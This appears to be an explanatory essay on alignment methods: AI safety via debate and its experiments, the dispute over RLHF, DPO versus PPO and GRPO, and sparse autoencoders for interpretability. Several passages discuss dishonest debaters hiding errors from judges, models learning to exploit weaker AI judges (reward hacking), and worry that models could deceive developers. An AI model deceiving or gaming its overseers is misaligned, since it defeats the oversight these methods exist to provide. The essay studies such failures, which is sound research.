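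*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other. Both systems see a question and give an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information. Only the winner gets a reward. After training, the developer can ask either system for an answer without holding a debate.

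In an example from Irving and colleagues, one debater suggests Alaska for a holiday and the other suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to know about passports beforehand, because each debater has a reason to bring up whatever the other left out.

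The method relies on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If this is true, the best strategy for both debaters is to be honest. But they say experiments are needed to determine whether it is true in any particular setting.

The theoretical argument for debate shows how a weak judge could settle a question that is too large to check in full. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 prime numbers below 100, when there are 25. The judge asks her to split the total, and she says there are 15 below 50 and 11 from 50 to 99. If her total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong too. Her opponent, Bob, points to the second, and Alice has to split that range in the same way. After at most seven rounds, they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test. For all numbers of up to 100 digits, about 330 rounds would be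 enough, although nobody could check every number.

In general, Alice should win the debate on a question q if

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

This means that Alice has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever Bob replies (x₁), she has a further reply (x₂), and so on, until the judge H decides in her favour. A judge who only checks a finished answer can handle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. With debate, the same judge can handle any problem in PSPACE, the much larger class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

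The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, and Irving and colleagues call it an analogy rather than a prediction about trained models. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that the theorem alone does not guarantee what a human judge could supervise. The theorem shows that winning strategies exist, but developers also need a training process that finds them.

Another difficulty is the "obfuscated arguments problem". In the primes example, Bob can count, so he always knows which half is wrong. But a dishonest debater may be able to produce a long, plausible argument with an error that the honest debater has no practical way to find. The honest debater may then lose despite knowing that the conclusion is false.

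Later protocols deal with part of this problem. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives rules under which an honest debater with limited computing power should have the advantage over a dishonest one. Prover-estimator debate, a 2025 protocol, avoids obfuscated arguments when a problem breaks into smaller ones in a sufficiently stable way. However, according to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), the guarantees of prover-estimator debate hold only on average and rest on a weaker notion of stable play. The 2026 paper offers a simpler protocol that covers the same problems, but nobody knows how many of the questions that matter for alignment are of this kind.

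### What experiments on debate have found

In the first experiment, two programs argued about which handwritten digit an image showed by revealing one pixel at a time to a simple classifier that couldn't see the rest. With six pixels revealed, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. This was encouraging, but the programs couldn't misreport a pixel, and most evidence in a real argument is harder to trust.

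Experiments with language began a few years later and gave mixed results. Researchers often compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for one answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises the experiments of 2023 and 2024 as showing that judges were more accurate with a debate than with a consultant who had to defend the wrong answer half the time. But debate helped most when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. When judges could see everything, debate often did no better than letting them answer alone. Some of debate's benefit therefore came from debaters quoting useful passages, which doesn't help much if the judge has all the evidence but can't understand it.

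Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested that harder case. One AI proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, another agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker AI judged whether it was correct. The judge could see both the problem and the solution. The gains are in points out of 100 on a score that measures how well the judge recognises both correct and incorrect solutions:

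| Problems | Debating model | Judge | Gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 15.7 |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and when the judge checked the critic's objections instead of summarising them. This explanation is still a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairs of models. A single critique brought nearly all the benefit, and further back-and-forth added nothing measurable. Using one critique is convenient for developers, but it differs greatly from the many rounds of argument in the 2018 theorem.

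Debate can also help human judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate raised people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues asked people to choose between two statements about unfamiliar topics in technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half of them began with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, but didn't improve after consultancy. Debate clearly corrected some mistakes, but guessing would have been right half the time, so 57.6% is still a poor basis for supervising a powerful system. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%.

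The same debates had less consistent effects on AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall was not quite statistically significant. This inconsistency matters because people can't judge millions of training debates themselves. Irving and colleagues had suggested training a model to predict the human judge's decisions, as RLHF does.

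A few researchers have begun to use debate for training, which was its original purpose. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which debate training with a weaker AI judge improved models' accuracy on mathematics, though the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) provides the first evidence that debate training leads to less reward hacking than ordinary AI feedback does. Reward hacking is when a model earns high scores without doing what its developers intended. The paper's suggestions for future work include tasks that no program can score, where better supervision would be most valuable.

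Debate was therefore an active research topic in 2026, but not an established replacement for RLHF. Christiano has attributed part of the delay to the size of the models required. He had expected debate and methods that break up tasks to start working in interesting ways with models the size of Curie, a mid-sized version of GPT-3, but later said that his estimate was too low by a factor of about 100.

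### The dispute over RLHF's effects

Christiano still defends his decision to work on RLHF. He argues that researchers can't make much progress on difficult alignment problems before trying basic solutions. People can predict that RLHF will eventually fail, but they learn more by building it and studying how it fails. Debate and recursive reward modelling also use many of the same techniques, so work on RLHF gave researchers practice they would need later.

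Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, similarly argues in a reply to Ngo's essay that researchers need RLHF as a baseline for evaluating debate. If they had gone straight to debate and it seemed to work, they wouldn't know whether the debate had helped or whether the model had simply benefited from human judgements.

The main objection to RLHF is that it made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued this in an exchange with Christiano soon after ChatGPT's release. Habryka considered RLHF almost the only important difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and estimated that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI.

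Christiano replied that imitating good conversations would have worked nearly as well. He thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because ordinary people could easily talk to it, and because few of them had noticed how good language models had become. He eventually found the $10 billion figure plausible as a share of all spending on AI, which Habryka put at $200 billion to $500 billion a year. They still disagreed about its importance. Christiano guessed that ChatGPT's release had brought highly capable AI forward by 1 to 4 weeks, and Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, though neither had a good way to check.

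Ngo cites the InstructGPT result in support of Habryka, but wrongly says that the 175-billion-parameter model had received supervised fine-tuning. That model was plain GPT-3, so the comparison can't show that RLHF works better than imitation. The same paper also compares InstructGPT with a 175-billion-parameter model that did receive supervised fine-tuning, and contractors preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time. That makes "nearly as well" hard to defend as a description of contractors' preferences, but it doesn't show how much less popular ChatGPT would have been without RLHF.

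Ngo and Habryka also cite Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which gave erratic and hostile replies in early 2023, as an example of a chatbot trained without RLHF. But Habryka was relying on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

The more commercially valuable RLHF was, the more likely some company would have developed it without Christiano's work. This weakens the case that his work made a large difference, and he makes much the same point. But the early systems at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all came from overlapping groups of researchers interested in safety, so it is hard to say how long an unrelated company would have taken.

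More broadly, Ngo complains that the promised successors "never came". He says he knows of only two attempts at OpenAI to do more principled research on scalable oversight, and that neither got very far. He suspects that many researchers wanted to do the work they did because it was exciting, prestigious and well paid, and then found safety arguments for it. He thinks the work on RLHF differed little from what someone trying only to make AI more capable would have done.

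The order of events doesn't settle whether he is right about their motives, because a researcher who sincerely wanted to reach debate and one who wanted a better product would both have started with RLHF. A better test is what they did once larger models made debate practical. Some of them returned to it in experiments since 2023, but these look small compared with the effort that companies put into their chatbots.

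Christiano has given probably the best argument against his own timing. Most of the methods meant to follow RLHF didn't work well with GPT-3 and improved only with later models. He acknowledges that researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and meanwhile worked on approaches that suited smaller models.

### Ease and commercial usefulness

Usefulness explains the choice of RLHF over supervised fine-tuning better than ease does. RLHF starts with supervised fine-tuning, then adds a reward model and a reinforcement learning algorithm. For the largest InstructGPT model, the reinforcement learning took about 12 times as much computing as the supervised fine-tuning (60 petaflop/s-days versus 4.9). Companies accepted the extra work because people preferred the results.

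The cost was small for a company that could afford to train GPT-3. Pretraining had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute, and the two later stages together added less than 2%. Ouyang and colleagues thought a method with a high alignment tax might not be adopted, so they counted RLHF's low tax as good news. A useful method that doubled the cost of training would have spread much more slowly.

Ease of use helps explain why RLHF came before debate. Ouyang and colleagues chose to improve existing models partly because this gave them a "clear empirical feedback loop", and they admitted that it didn't directly address the problems that arise only with superhuman systems. They could train a model with RLHF and ask contractors which answers they liked, whereas debate would have required models that could argue well and a way to tell whether the judge had reached the right answer or just the more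 persuasive one.

In 2018 there was a good case that debate was more promising than RLHF for highly capable systems, because it was designed for questions that people can't judge alone. But no model could yet debate usefully in ordinary language, and researchers couldn't have found this out much sooner without trying. So it was reasonable to choose RLHF first, even for someone who cared only about the long term. The modest effort on debate since 2023, when models became able to do it, is harder to excuse, though given the mixed results, a larger effort might also have disappointed.

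Companies that use RLHF can also switch methods fairly freely. A company that wants to train with debate can reuse its reward-model software, its contractors and much of its experience. Liebowitz and Margolis would see this as a benefit that a rival method can share, which makes lock-in less likely. The bigger obstacle is that a company has little commercial reason to pay for better supervision while its customers are happy with answers they can judge for themselves.

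### Post-training in 2026

Leading developers now combine several kinds of feedback. Programs can often check answers in mathematics and programming, where models have improved quickly. Elasky and colleagues report that post-training still relies heavily on ratings from human experts or other AI models for writing, planning experiments and other work that is harder to score. Human ratings are expensive and usually arrive after the model has changed. AI ratings are cheap and fast but less reliable, and a model can learn to exploit their mistakes.

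In 2022, Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, an influential form of AI feedback. People write a list of principles, and a model uses them to criticise and revise its own answers. An AI then compares pairs of answers according to the principles, and its choices replace contractors' judgements of harmfulness in training the reward model. The reinforcement learning works much as it did for InstructGPT. Companies also ask experts to write detailed marking criteria, or rubrics, for an AI to apply. People still decide what counts as a good answer, but they read far fewer answers.

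Ngo regards AI feedback as a poor substitute for the methods that Christiano, Irving and Leike proposed. He worries that Anthropic now uses AI assistance so widely that it can't reliably tell whether its models are deceiving it. Like recursive reward modelling, AI feedback uses AI systems to help with the judging, but a written list of principles doesn't help a judge notice an error it can't understand.

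A critic might help with that, and a company that already trains on AI ratings could add one without replacing the rest of its system. However, Elasky and colleagues tested critics only on programming and logic problems that a program could grade, where developers need a critic least.

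## Direct preference optimisation and the role of software libraries

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the clearest example in alignment research of a method that spread because it was simple. In early 2023, few groups outside the leading companies could get RLHF to work. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* that many were struggling to reproduce it with open software, and that most open models promoted as "aligned" had only had supervised fine-tuning. That May, *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) offered a much simpler way to train on the same pairs of preferred and rejected answers that RLHF uses.

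### How DPO removes the reward model

RLHF looks for a model π that earns a high average reward r, minus a penalty β log(π/π₀) for drifting from the starting model π₀. For any given reward, mathematicians already knew what the best possible model looks like:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best model shifts the starting model's probabilities towards answers with a high reward. Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over every possible answer y, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute this sum, because a model that chooses from 50,000 pieces of words has about 10⁴⁷ possible answers that are just ten pieces long.

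Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the equation to give the reward in terms of the model:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The loss used to train a reward model depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers. Both answers respond to the same prompt x, so β log Z(x) is the same for each and disappears in the subtraction. That leaves the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ(β log(π(y_w|x) / π₀(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x) / π₀(y_l|x)))

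As before, y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. Every term can be calculated from the two models' probabilities, so the method does not need a separate reward model.

Suppose β is 0.1, the paper's usual setting, and training has raised the log-probability ratio of the preferred answer to 2 and lowered that of the rejected answer to −1. The preferred answer is now about 7.4 times as likely as it was before training, and the rejected answer is about 37% as likely. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3. The function σ turns this into a probability of 57%, which gives a loss of 0.55. Before training, both ratios were 0 and the loss was 0.69.

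The size of each adjustment also depends on the margin. This pair has a weight of 0.43, but if the model had favoured the rejected answer by the same amount, the weight would be 0.57. Training therefore concentrates on pairs the model still gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

DPO and RLHF have the same ideal solution if people's choices follow the formula both methods assume and there is enough data. With limited data, they can produce quite different models.

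### The engineering that PPO needs

PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used in early RLHF, needs four models: the main model, the starting model, the reward model and a value model. The value model predicts how much reward an answer will get, and PPO uses that prediction to measure whether the answer did better or worse than expected.

| | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Models in memory | Main, starting, reward and value models | Main and starting models |
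| Extra stage beforehand | Train a reward model | None |
| Work during training | The model writes new answers, which the reward model scores | The two models calculate the probabilities of existing answers |
| Settings that matter most | Drift penalty, batch size, scaling of rewards and others | β and the learning rate |

If each model has 7 billion parameters at two bytes each, the weights take up 56 gigabytes with PPO and 28 with DPO. Training with either method needs considerably more memory than that. Generating new answers token by token is also slow.

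PPO's settings can determine whether it works. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained a 34-billion-parameter model on programming problems. Given five attempts at each introductory problem, the model solved 38.6% before PPO and only 18.0% after a basic version of PPO, so a team that stopped there would have concluded that PPO made its model much worse. Rescaling the estimates of how much better or worse each answer did than expected brought the figure to 38.1%. Training on larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and gradually updating the starting model used in the penalty raised it to 44.4%.

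Rafailov and colleagues published code for the DPO loss in fewer than ten lines. Early users soon found that DPO still needed some tuning.

### How DPO spread

The DPO paper appeared on 29 May 2023. Nine weeks later, Hugging Face added a ready-made DPO trainer to TRL, its free library for post-training. The *TRL* page in CERN's software repository dates that release, version 0.5.0, to 2 August. PyUp's copy of the release notes describes the trainer as available "for anyone that wants to use it".

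The first well-known model trained with DPO, Zephyr, came out in October. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) used TRL to train the 7-billion-parameter model on 16 chips, in runs that typically took two to four hours. Zephyr scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. Llama 2 Chat, which was ten times larger and had been trained with RLHF on a great deal of human feedback, scored 6.86. Zephyr was much weaker than the leading commercial models at mathematics and programming, and its developers did not consider safety.

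Zephyr's MT-Bench score probably overstated its quality somewhat. GPT-4 rated the answers in Zephyr's preference data and also scored the benchmark, so Zephyr may have gained points by learning to produce the kind of answers GPT-4 rates highly.

Lambert attributes the delay between May and October to the time people needed to find suitable data and a learning rate that worked, which was surprisingly low. After that, the recipe was easy to copy. Interconnects' *RLHF progress*, a newsletter post from the time, reports that the first DPO run on the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 2 succeeded with Zephyr's settings. The writer had never had a first run succeed before. Meta's Llama 3 Instruct and Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4 later used DPO or a variant of it, so it appealed to well-funded groups too.

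In *Life after DPO*, Lambert (2024) predicted that DPO models would outnumber any other kind because DPO was extremely simple to implement and worked well with existing training libraries. Simplicity did not always lead to adoption. SLiC-HF, an earlier method that also trained directly on preferences, never caught on, and Lambert admits that the reasons are hard to untangle. According to Interconnects' *Do we need RL for RLHF?*, the developers of Starling, another 7-billion-parameter model, called DPO simpler to implement but chose a reinforcement learning algorithm.

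### What download counts can prove

Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026) reports 3 million monthly downloads for TRL in March 2026, compared with 101,600 for veRL, a library built for large-scale reinforcement learning, and 3,600 for OpenRLHF. The ranking is different by GitHub stars, which programmers give to projects they like. veRL had 20,200 stars and TRL 17,800, while LLaMA-Factory had 69,000 but only 25,600 monthly downloads.

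A download count includes repeated and automatic installations, and misses people who copy the code from GitHub. It also doesn't show how many people used DPO, because TRL contains more than 75 training methods. Ecosyste.ms' *trl* lists about 2.4 million downloads in one month but only 47 published packages that depend on the library. Hugging Face acknowledges that it can't easily measure TRL's full use, because most of it is private. The counts do show that TRL is important infrastructure, but not that it caused people to choose DPO.

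According to TRL's release notes, the library already had a PPO trainer when it added one for DPO, so its users could choose between two ready-made tools. Availability in a library therefore can't by itself explain why they preferred DPO. The differences in memory, speed and tuning are a better explanation, although the DPO trainer must have saved many groups some work.

The library's influence is also hard to separate from that of its developers. Kashif Rasul, who contributed the DPO trainer, co-wrote the Zephyr paper, and the rest of the Zephyr team also worked under Hugging Face's name. They provided the tool, a successful example and public instructions for repeating it. Each might have been less effective without the others.

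A method's popularity also affects how well software libraries support it. Hugging Face moves a method from TRL's experimental section to its stable one when it has enough users to justify the work of maintaining it. Popular methods therefore get more dependable software, which makes them easier for later users to adopt. This is a small but clear case of Arthur's increasing returns.

### Comparisons of DPO and PPO

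The first tests favoured DPO. Rafailov and colleagues used each method to train a 6-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for the PPO model's. When people compared the two models' summaries directly, they chose DPO's 58% of the time. However, 6 billion parameters was the largest size tested. In the dialogue test, Rafailov and colleagues used a PPO model that somebody else had trained, and they couldn't get it to do better than its base model. PPO may have looked worse than it was because it is hard to tune.

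Xu and colleagues put much more work into PPO and got the opposite result. On a set of general conversations, GPT-4 rated PPO's answers better 42% of the time and DPO's better 30% of the time, and the rest were ties. They also tested iterative DPO, in which the model generates new answers, a reward model or a program labels them, and DPO trains on the result.

| Test | Before preference training | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
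|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, 7-billion-parameter model | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Introductory programming, 34-billion-parameter model | 38.6% | not tested | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| Competition programming, 34-billion-parameter model | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

The 0% result looks like a failed training run, since the model had begun to write meaningless code. Better settings might have prevented this. But iterative DPO used nearly perfect feedback from automatic tests and still made the model worse at programming. PPO didn't always help either. A 7-billion-parameter model solved 30.0% of the introductory problems before PPO and 29.4% afterwards.

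Xu and colleagues think DPO's weakness comes from its fixed data. DPO's loss depends only on the two answers in each pair, so training can make a third answer more likely even though nobody judged it. In their extreme example, DPO gives a 90% probability to an answer that the starting model would never produce. This exact case can't arise in a real language model, which gives every answer at least a tiny probability, but in a small simulation DPO raised the probability of one unjudged answer from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO trains on answers the model has just generated, so its penalty for drifting from the starting model applies to the answers the model currently tends to produce.

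Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods more evenly in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They trained the same 13-billion-parameter model with each method on five preference datasets, then tested it on 11 benchmarks. PPO scored an average of 0.7 points higher out of 100. It did better at programming (by 2.9 points), safety (2.3) and reasoning (1.3), but worse at truthfulness (2.5).

Nearly all of the safety gain came from one dataset of conversations rated by members of the public. On the other four datasets, DPO was very slightly safer on average. The paper also states in one sentence that DPO beat PPO on a newer model, Llama 3, but the accompanying results show PPO ahead by 64.9 to 64.1.

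The choice of data mattered far more than the choice of algorithm. Across 14 datasets, DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. Ivison and colleagues say PPO needs significantly more compute than DPO, but they didn't measure the difference. A small group with limited time would have done better to look for good data than to replace DPO with PPO.

Choosing DPO for ordinary chatbots in 2023 therefore meant giving up little or nothing. Many groups would otherwise have done no preference training, so DPO probably widened research, as cheaper access to engineered mice did in genetics. By mid-2024, however, anyone who wanted a model to solve hard programming problems had good reason to prefer PPO.

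Many researchers responded by modifying DPO. ORPO and SimPO remove the starting model from the loss, so only one model has to stay in memory. KTO can learn from judgements of single answers instead of pairs. Ivison and colleagues cite comparisons in which such variants performed about as well as DPO. Several of these changes made DPO even easier to use, but didn't address the objection that it trains on fixed answers.

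### The return of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning became popular again when developers began training models on tasks that a program can check, because the program can replace the reward model. The language model still has to write new answers during training, which is the slow step that DPO avoids.

Most of this work uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Hugging Face credits to a 2024 paper by Shao and colleagues. DeepSeek used it to train R1, as *GRPO-RM* (2025) notes. GRPO removes PPO's value model. The main model writes several answers to the same question, and GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for the group:

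advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model gives eight answers to a mathematics problem and two are correct. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong answer about −0.6, so training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

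*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) explains that removing the value model, as GRPO does, saves computing and avoids a source of instability. GRPO has its own problems, such as the model tending to settle on very similar answers. In the *AgentArk* (2026) experiments, PPO was more accurate than GRPO in six of eight comparisons, but never by more than 0.7 points. The paper still recommends GRPO for large-scale use because it needs much less computing. Ease of use therefore helped GRPO displace PPO, even though both are harder to run than DPO.

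In the experiments behind *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026), a full DPO run still took an estimated 32.6 hours on one chip, compared with 11 hours for supervised fine-tuning. Each GRPO run needed four chips. The researchers used TRL for DPO and a tool based on veRL for GRPO, so they weren't limited to one library.

DPO is still used. *WildTrace* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter version of the open model Olmo 3 with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then GRPO. PPO has declined more, at least among users of Hugging Face's TRL library, where the documentation's 2026 trainer list marks PPO as experimental but not DPO or GRPO.

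### Whether the field was ever locked in

Open-model developers took up DPO in late 2023 and had turned much of their attention to reinforcement learning by 2025. This shift was very quick compared with nuclear power, which suggests that lock-in was weak. Switching was easy, and developers could even add GRPO after DPO without giving anything up.

Software libraries also helped. Hugging Face describes how reward models looked essential with PPO, became optional with DPO and then returned as automatic checkers. Its programmers responded by keeping the code for each method in its TRL library largely separate, even when this meant duplicating code, so that a new method wouldn't force them to rewrite the others. However, a library mainly makes it easier to switch between the methods it supports. TRL has trainers for PPO, DPO, GRPO and many related methods, but none for debate.

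Developers also switched from DPO to reinforcement learning where the improvement was easiest to see. The gap between DPO and PPO was small and uneven in ordinary conversation but very large in competition programming, where automatic tests showed it within days of training. Developers then adopted reinforcement learning most eagerly for mathematics and programming, and many kept DPO for general preferences.

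The history of DPO supports both explanations. Lock-in was weak, and benchmark scores gave developers a clear reason to switch. This history can't show what would have happened without those scores, because no rival to DPO in this period was clearly better in a way that benchmarks missed.

These switches also did little to test whether the field would choose a more promising method over an easier one. DPO has the same goal as RLHF, so it has the same difficulty when people can no longer judge a model's work. GRPO with automatic checking avoids that difficulty only for tasks that a program can check. If one of these methods will fail only on systems far more capable than today's, current benchmarks may give developers no reason to abandon it.

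## Sparse autoencoders in interpretability research

Benchmarks score a model's answers, but a model can give good answers for bad reasons. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside the model. In late 2023, many of them took up the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that represents a model's internal activity as a few active features drawn from a large set. Their hopes were high. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), one of the first papers on the subject, describes an "ambitious dream" of listing all of a model's features to guarantee that it won't do anything dangerous, such as deceiving people.

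### Why single neurons are hard to interpret

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Many of these numbers, or neurons, are polysemantic, meaning they respond to seemingly unrelated things. This makes them harder to interpret than if each stood for one concept.

The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, a pattern spread across many neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons but has to represent three concepts. Text about dogs activates the first neuron, text about tax activates the second, and French text activates both, in the proportion 0.6 to 0.8. Someone who sees only that the first neuron is active can't tell whether the text is about dogs or in French.

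### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns the activations x into a score for each feature and sets low scores to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining score by that feature's direction and adds the results together to rebuild the activations. Training adjusts both parts to reduce

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

where x̂ is the rebuilt version, ‖x − x̂‖² is the squared error and λ sets the price of each active feature. Many versions penalise the sum of the scores instead of counting the features, which also makes the scores too small.

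In the example, the three directions are (1, 0) for dogs, (0, 1) for tax and (0.6, 0.8) for French. Suppose the activations are (1.2, 1.6). The encoder multiplies them by each direction and gets 1.2 for dogs, 1.6 for tax and 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 1.6 = 2.0 for French. If it sets every score below 1.8 to zero, only French remains. The decoder then calculates 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), which exactly matches the original activations.

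| Description of (1.2, 1.6) | Squared error | Active features | Loss if λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| French 2.0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Dogs 1.2 and tax 1.6 | 0 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Nothing | 4 | 0 | 4.0 |

The first two descriptions are equally accurate, but the first is cheaper because it uses one feature.

The penalty can also remove real information. If the French text mentions tax in passing, the activations might be (1.2, 1.7). Using only the French feature gives an error of 0.0036 and a loss of 0.1036. Adding a small amount of the tax feature removes the error but raises the loss to 0.2, so the SAE achieves a lower loss by leaving tax out. With λ at 0.001, including tax would give the lower loss.

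A real SAE learns its directions during training, instead of being given them and their names like the three above. People or language models then read the texts that activate each feature most and suggest a label. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), the SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, had 73,728 features each, with about 80 to 320 active at a time.

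### Why so many researchers took it up

In early work, researchers used SAEs to find features for DNA sequences and legal language in small models. Companies soon applied the method to much larger models, including Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. Researchers also kept improving the design, and *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) lists eight versions published between October 2023 and December 2024.

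Newcomers could work with SAEs without training their own. In July 2024 Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope*, a large free set of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. The website Neuronpedia lets anyone type in a sentence and see which features become active. The software library SAELens offers ready-made SAEs for other models. *A peek inside the black box part 1*, an account of one such project, uses the old model GPT-2 Small because SAELens already had SAEs for it and it would run on consumer hardware.

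Training a new SAE also took little compute. Korznikov and colleagues trained each of theirs in about 12 hours on one chip. A student with a new idea for the encoder could therefore train an SAE overnight and check whether it rebuilt the activations more accurately with the same number of features.

### What the quick scores measured

A better score on that test doesn't show that an SAE has found the concepts the model uses, let alone that it can help make the model safe. Nobody has a list of the true concepts to compare the SAE's results with. Kantamneni and colleagues describe the usual measures as "tractable to optimize" but not necessarily aligned with the goal of understanding models.

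Korznikov and colleagues tested how misleading the scores can be by making artificial activations from 3,200 directions they had chosen. Four kinds of SAE each explained about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three of them found only 7–9% of the directions, and the best found 43%. They mostly found the directions that occurred most often. This is worrying for safety, because the behaviour that researchers most want to catch may be rare.

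They also trained SAEs on real models while holding some parts of the SAEs at or near random values. These SAEs scored almost as well as normal ones on how easily a language model could explain their features (0.87 compared with 0.90) and on picking out known concepts (0.69 compared with 0.72). In one version, each feature's direction had to stay within about 37 degrees of its random starting point, which still leaves a lot of room to learn. The result is better evidence that the tests are weak than that SAE features are meaningless.

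Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, the team concluded that it had made "significant tactical errors" by tracking reconstruction and sparsity instead of performance on useful tasks. It had started the work to find out whether SAEs could make a model's activations understandable, but learned little about this in the first six months.

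### Tests against simpler methods

In early 2025, three groups of researchers published comparisons between SAEs and simpler methods on tasks that people might actually want to do.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) included two tasks, both run on Gemma 2 models. One was detecting whether a text contained a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The other was steering, or changing a model's activations so that its answers include the concept. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that completely ignored the instruction scored 0 even if it included the concept.

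The main alternative to sparse autoencoders is difference in means, a simple form of representation engineering. It takes the average activations for texts with a concept and subtracts the average for texts without it. The detection score below is the chance that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Steering | Detection |
|---|---|---|
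| Asking the model in a prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature with an automatic label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |

Even a program that only counted words scored 0.914 for detection. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels explain some of the SAEs' weakness. Detection improved greatly when they used labelled examples to choose the feature, but steering did not.

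In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) got much better steering by labeling features with tags from Stack Exchange posts and adjusting the strength for each feature. Their SAEs came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources, though they still did worse than prompting. However, the study first removed features that seemed unlikely to steer well, then kept only the 50 best-matching pairs of features and labels. The result shows that some SAE features steer well, but not that an SAE will have a good one for whatever concept a developer needs.

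Kantamneni and colleagues tested probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. They collected 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. They expected SAEs to help most in difficult conditions, so they tried small datasets, unbalanced datasets, wrong labels and test data that differed from the training data. Adding SAE probes to the methods a researcher could already choose from brought no consistent improvement in any of these conditions. In ordinary conditions, SAE probes beat the other methods on only 2.2% of the datasets.

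A feature can appear to represent a concept when it is closer to a detector for specific words. One feature picked out the phrase "living room" in English almost perfectly, with a score of 0.99. When the researchers translated the text into French, its score fell to 0.64 because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all.

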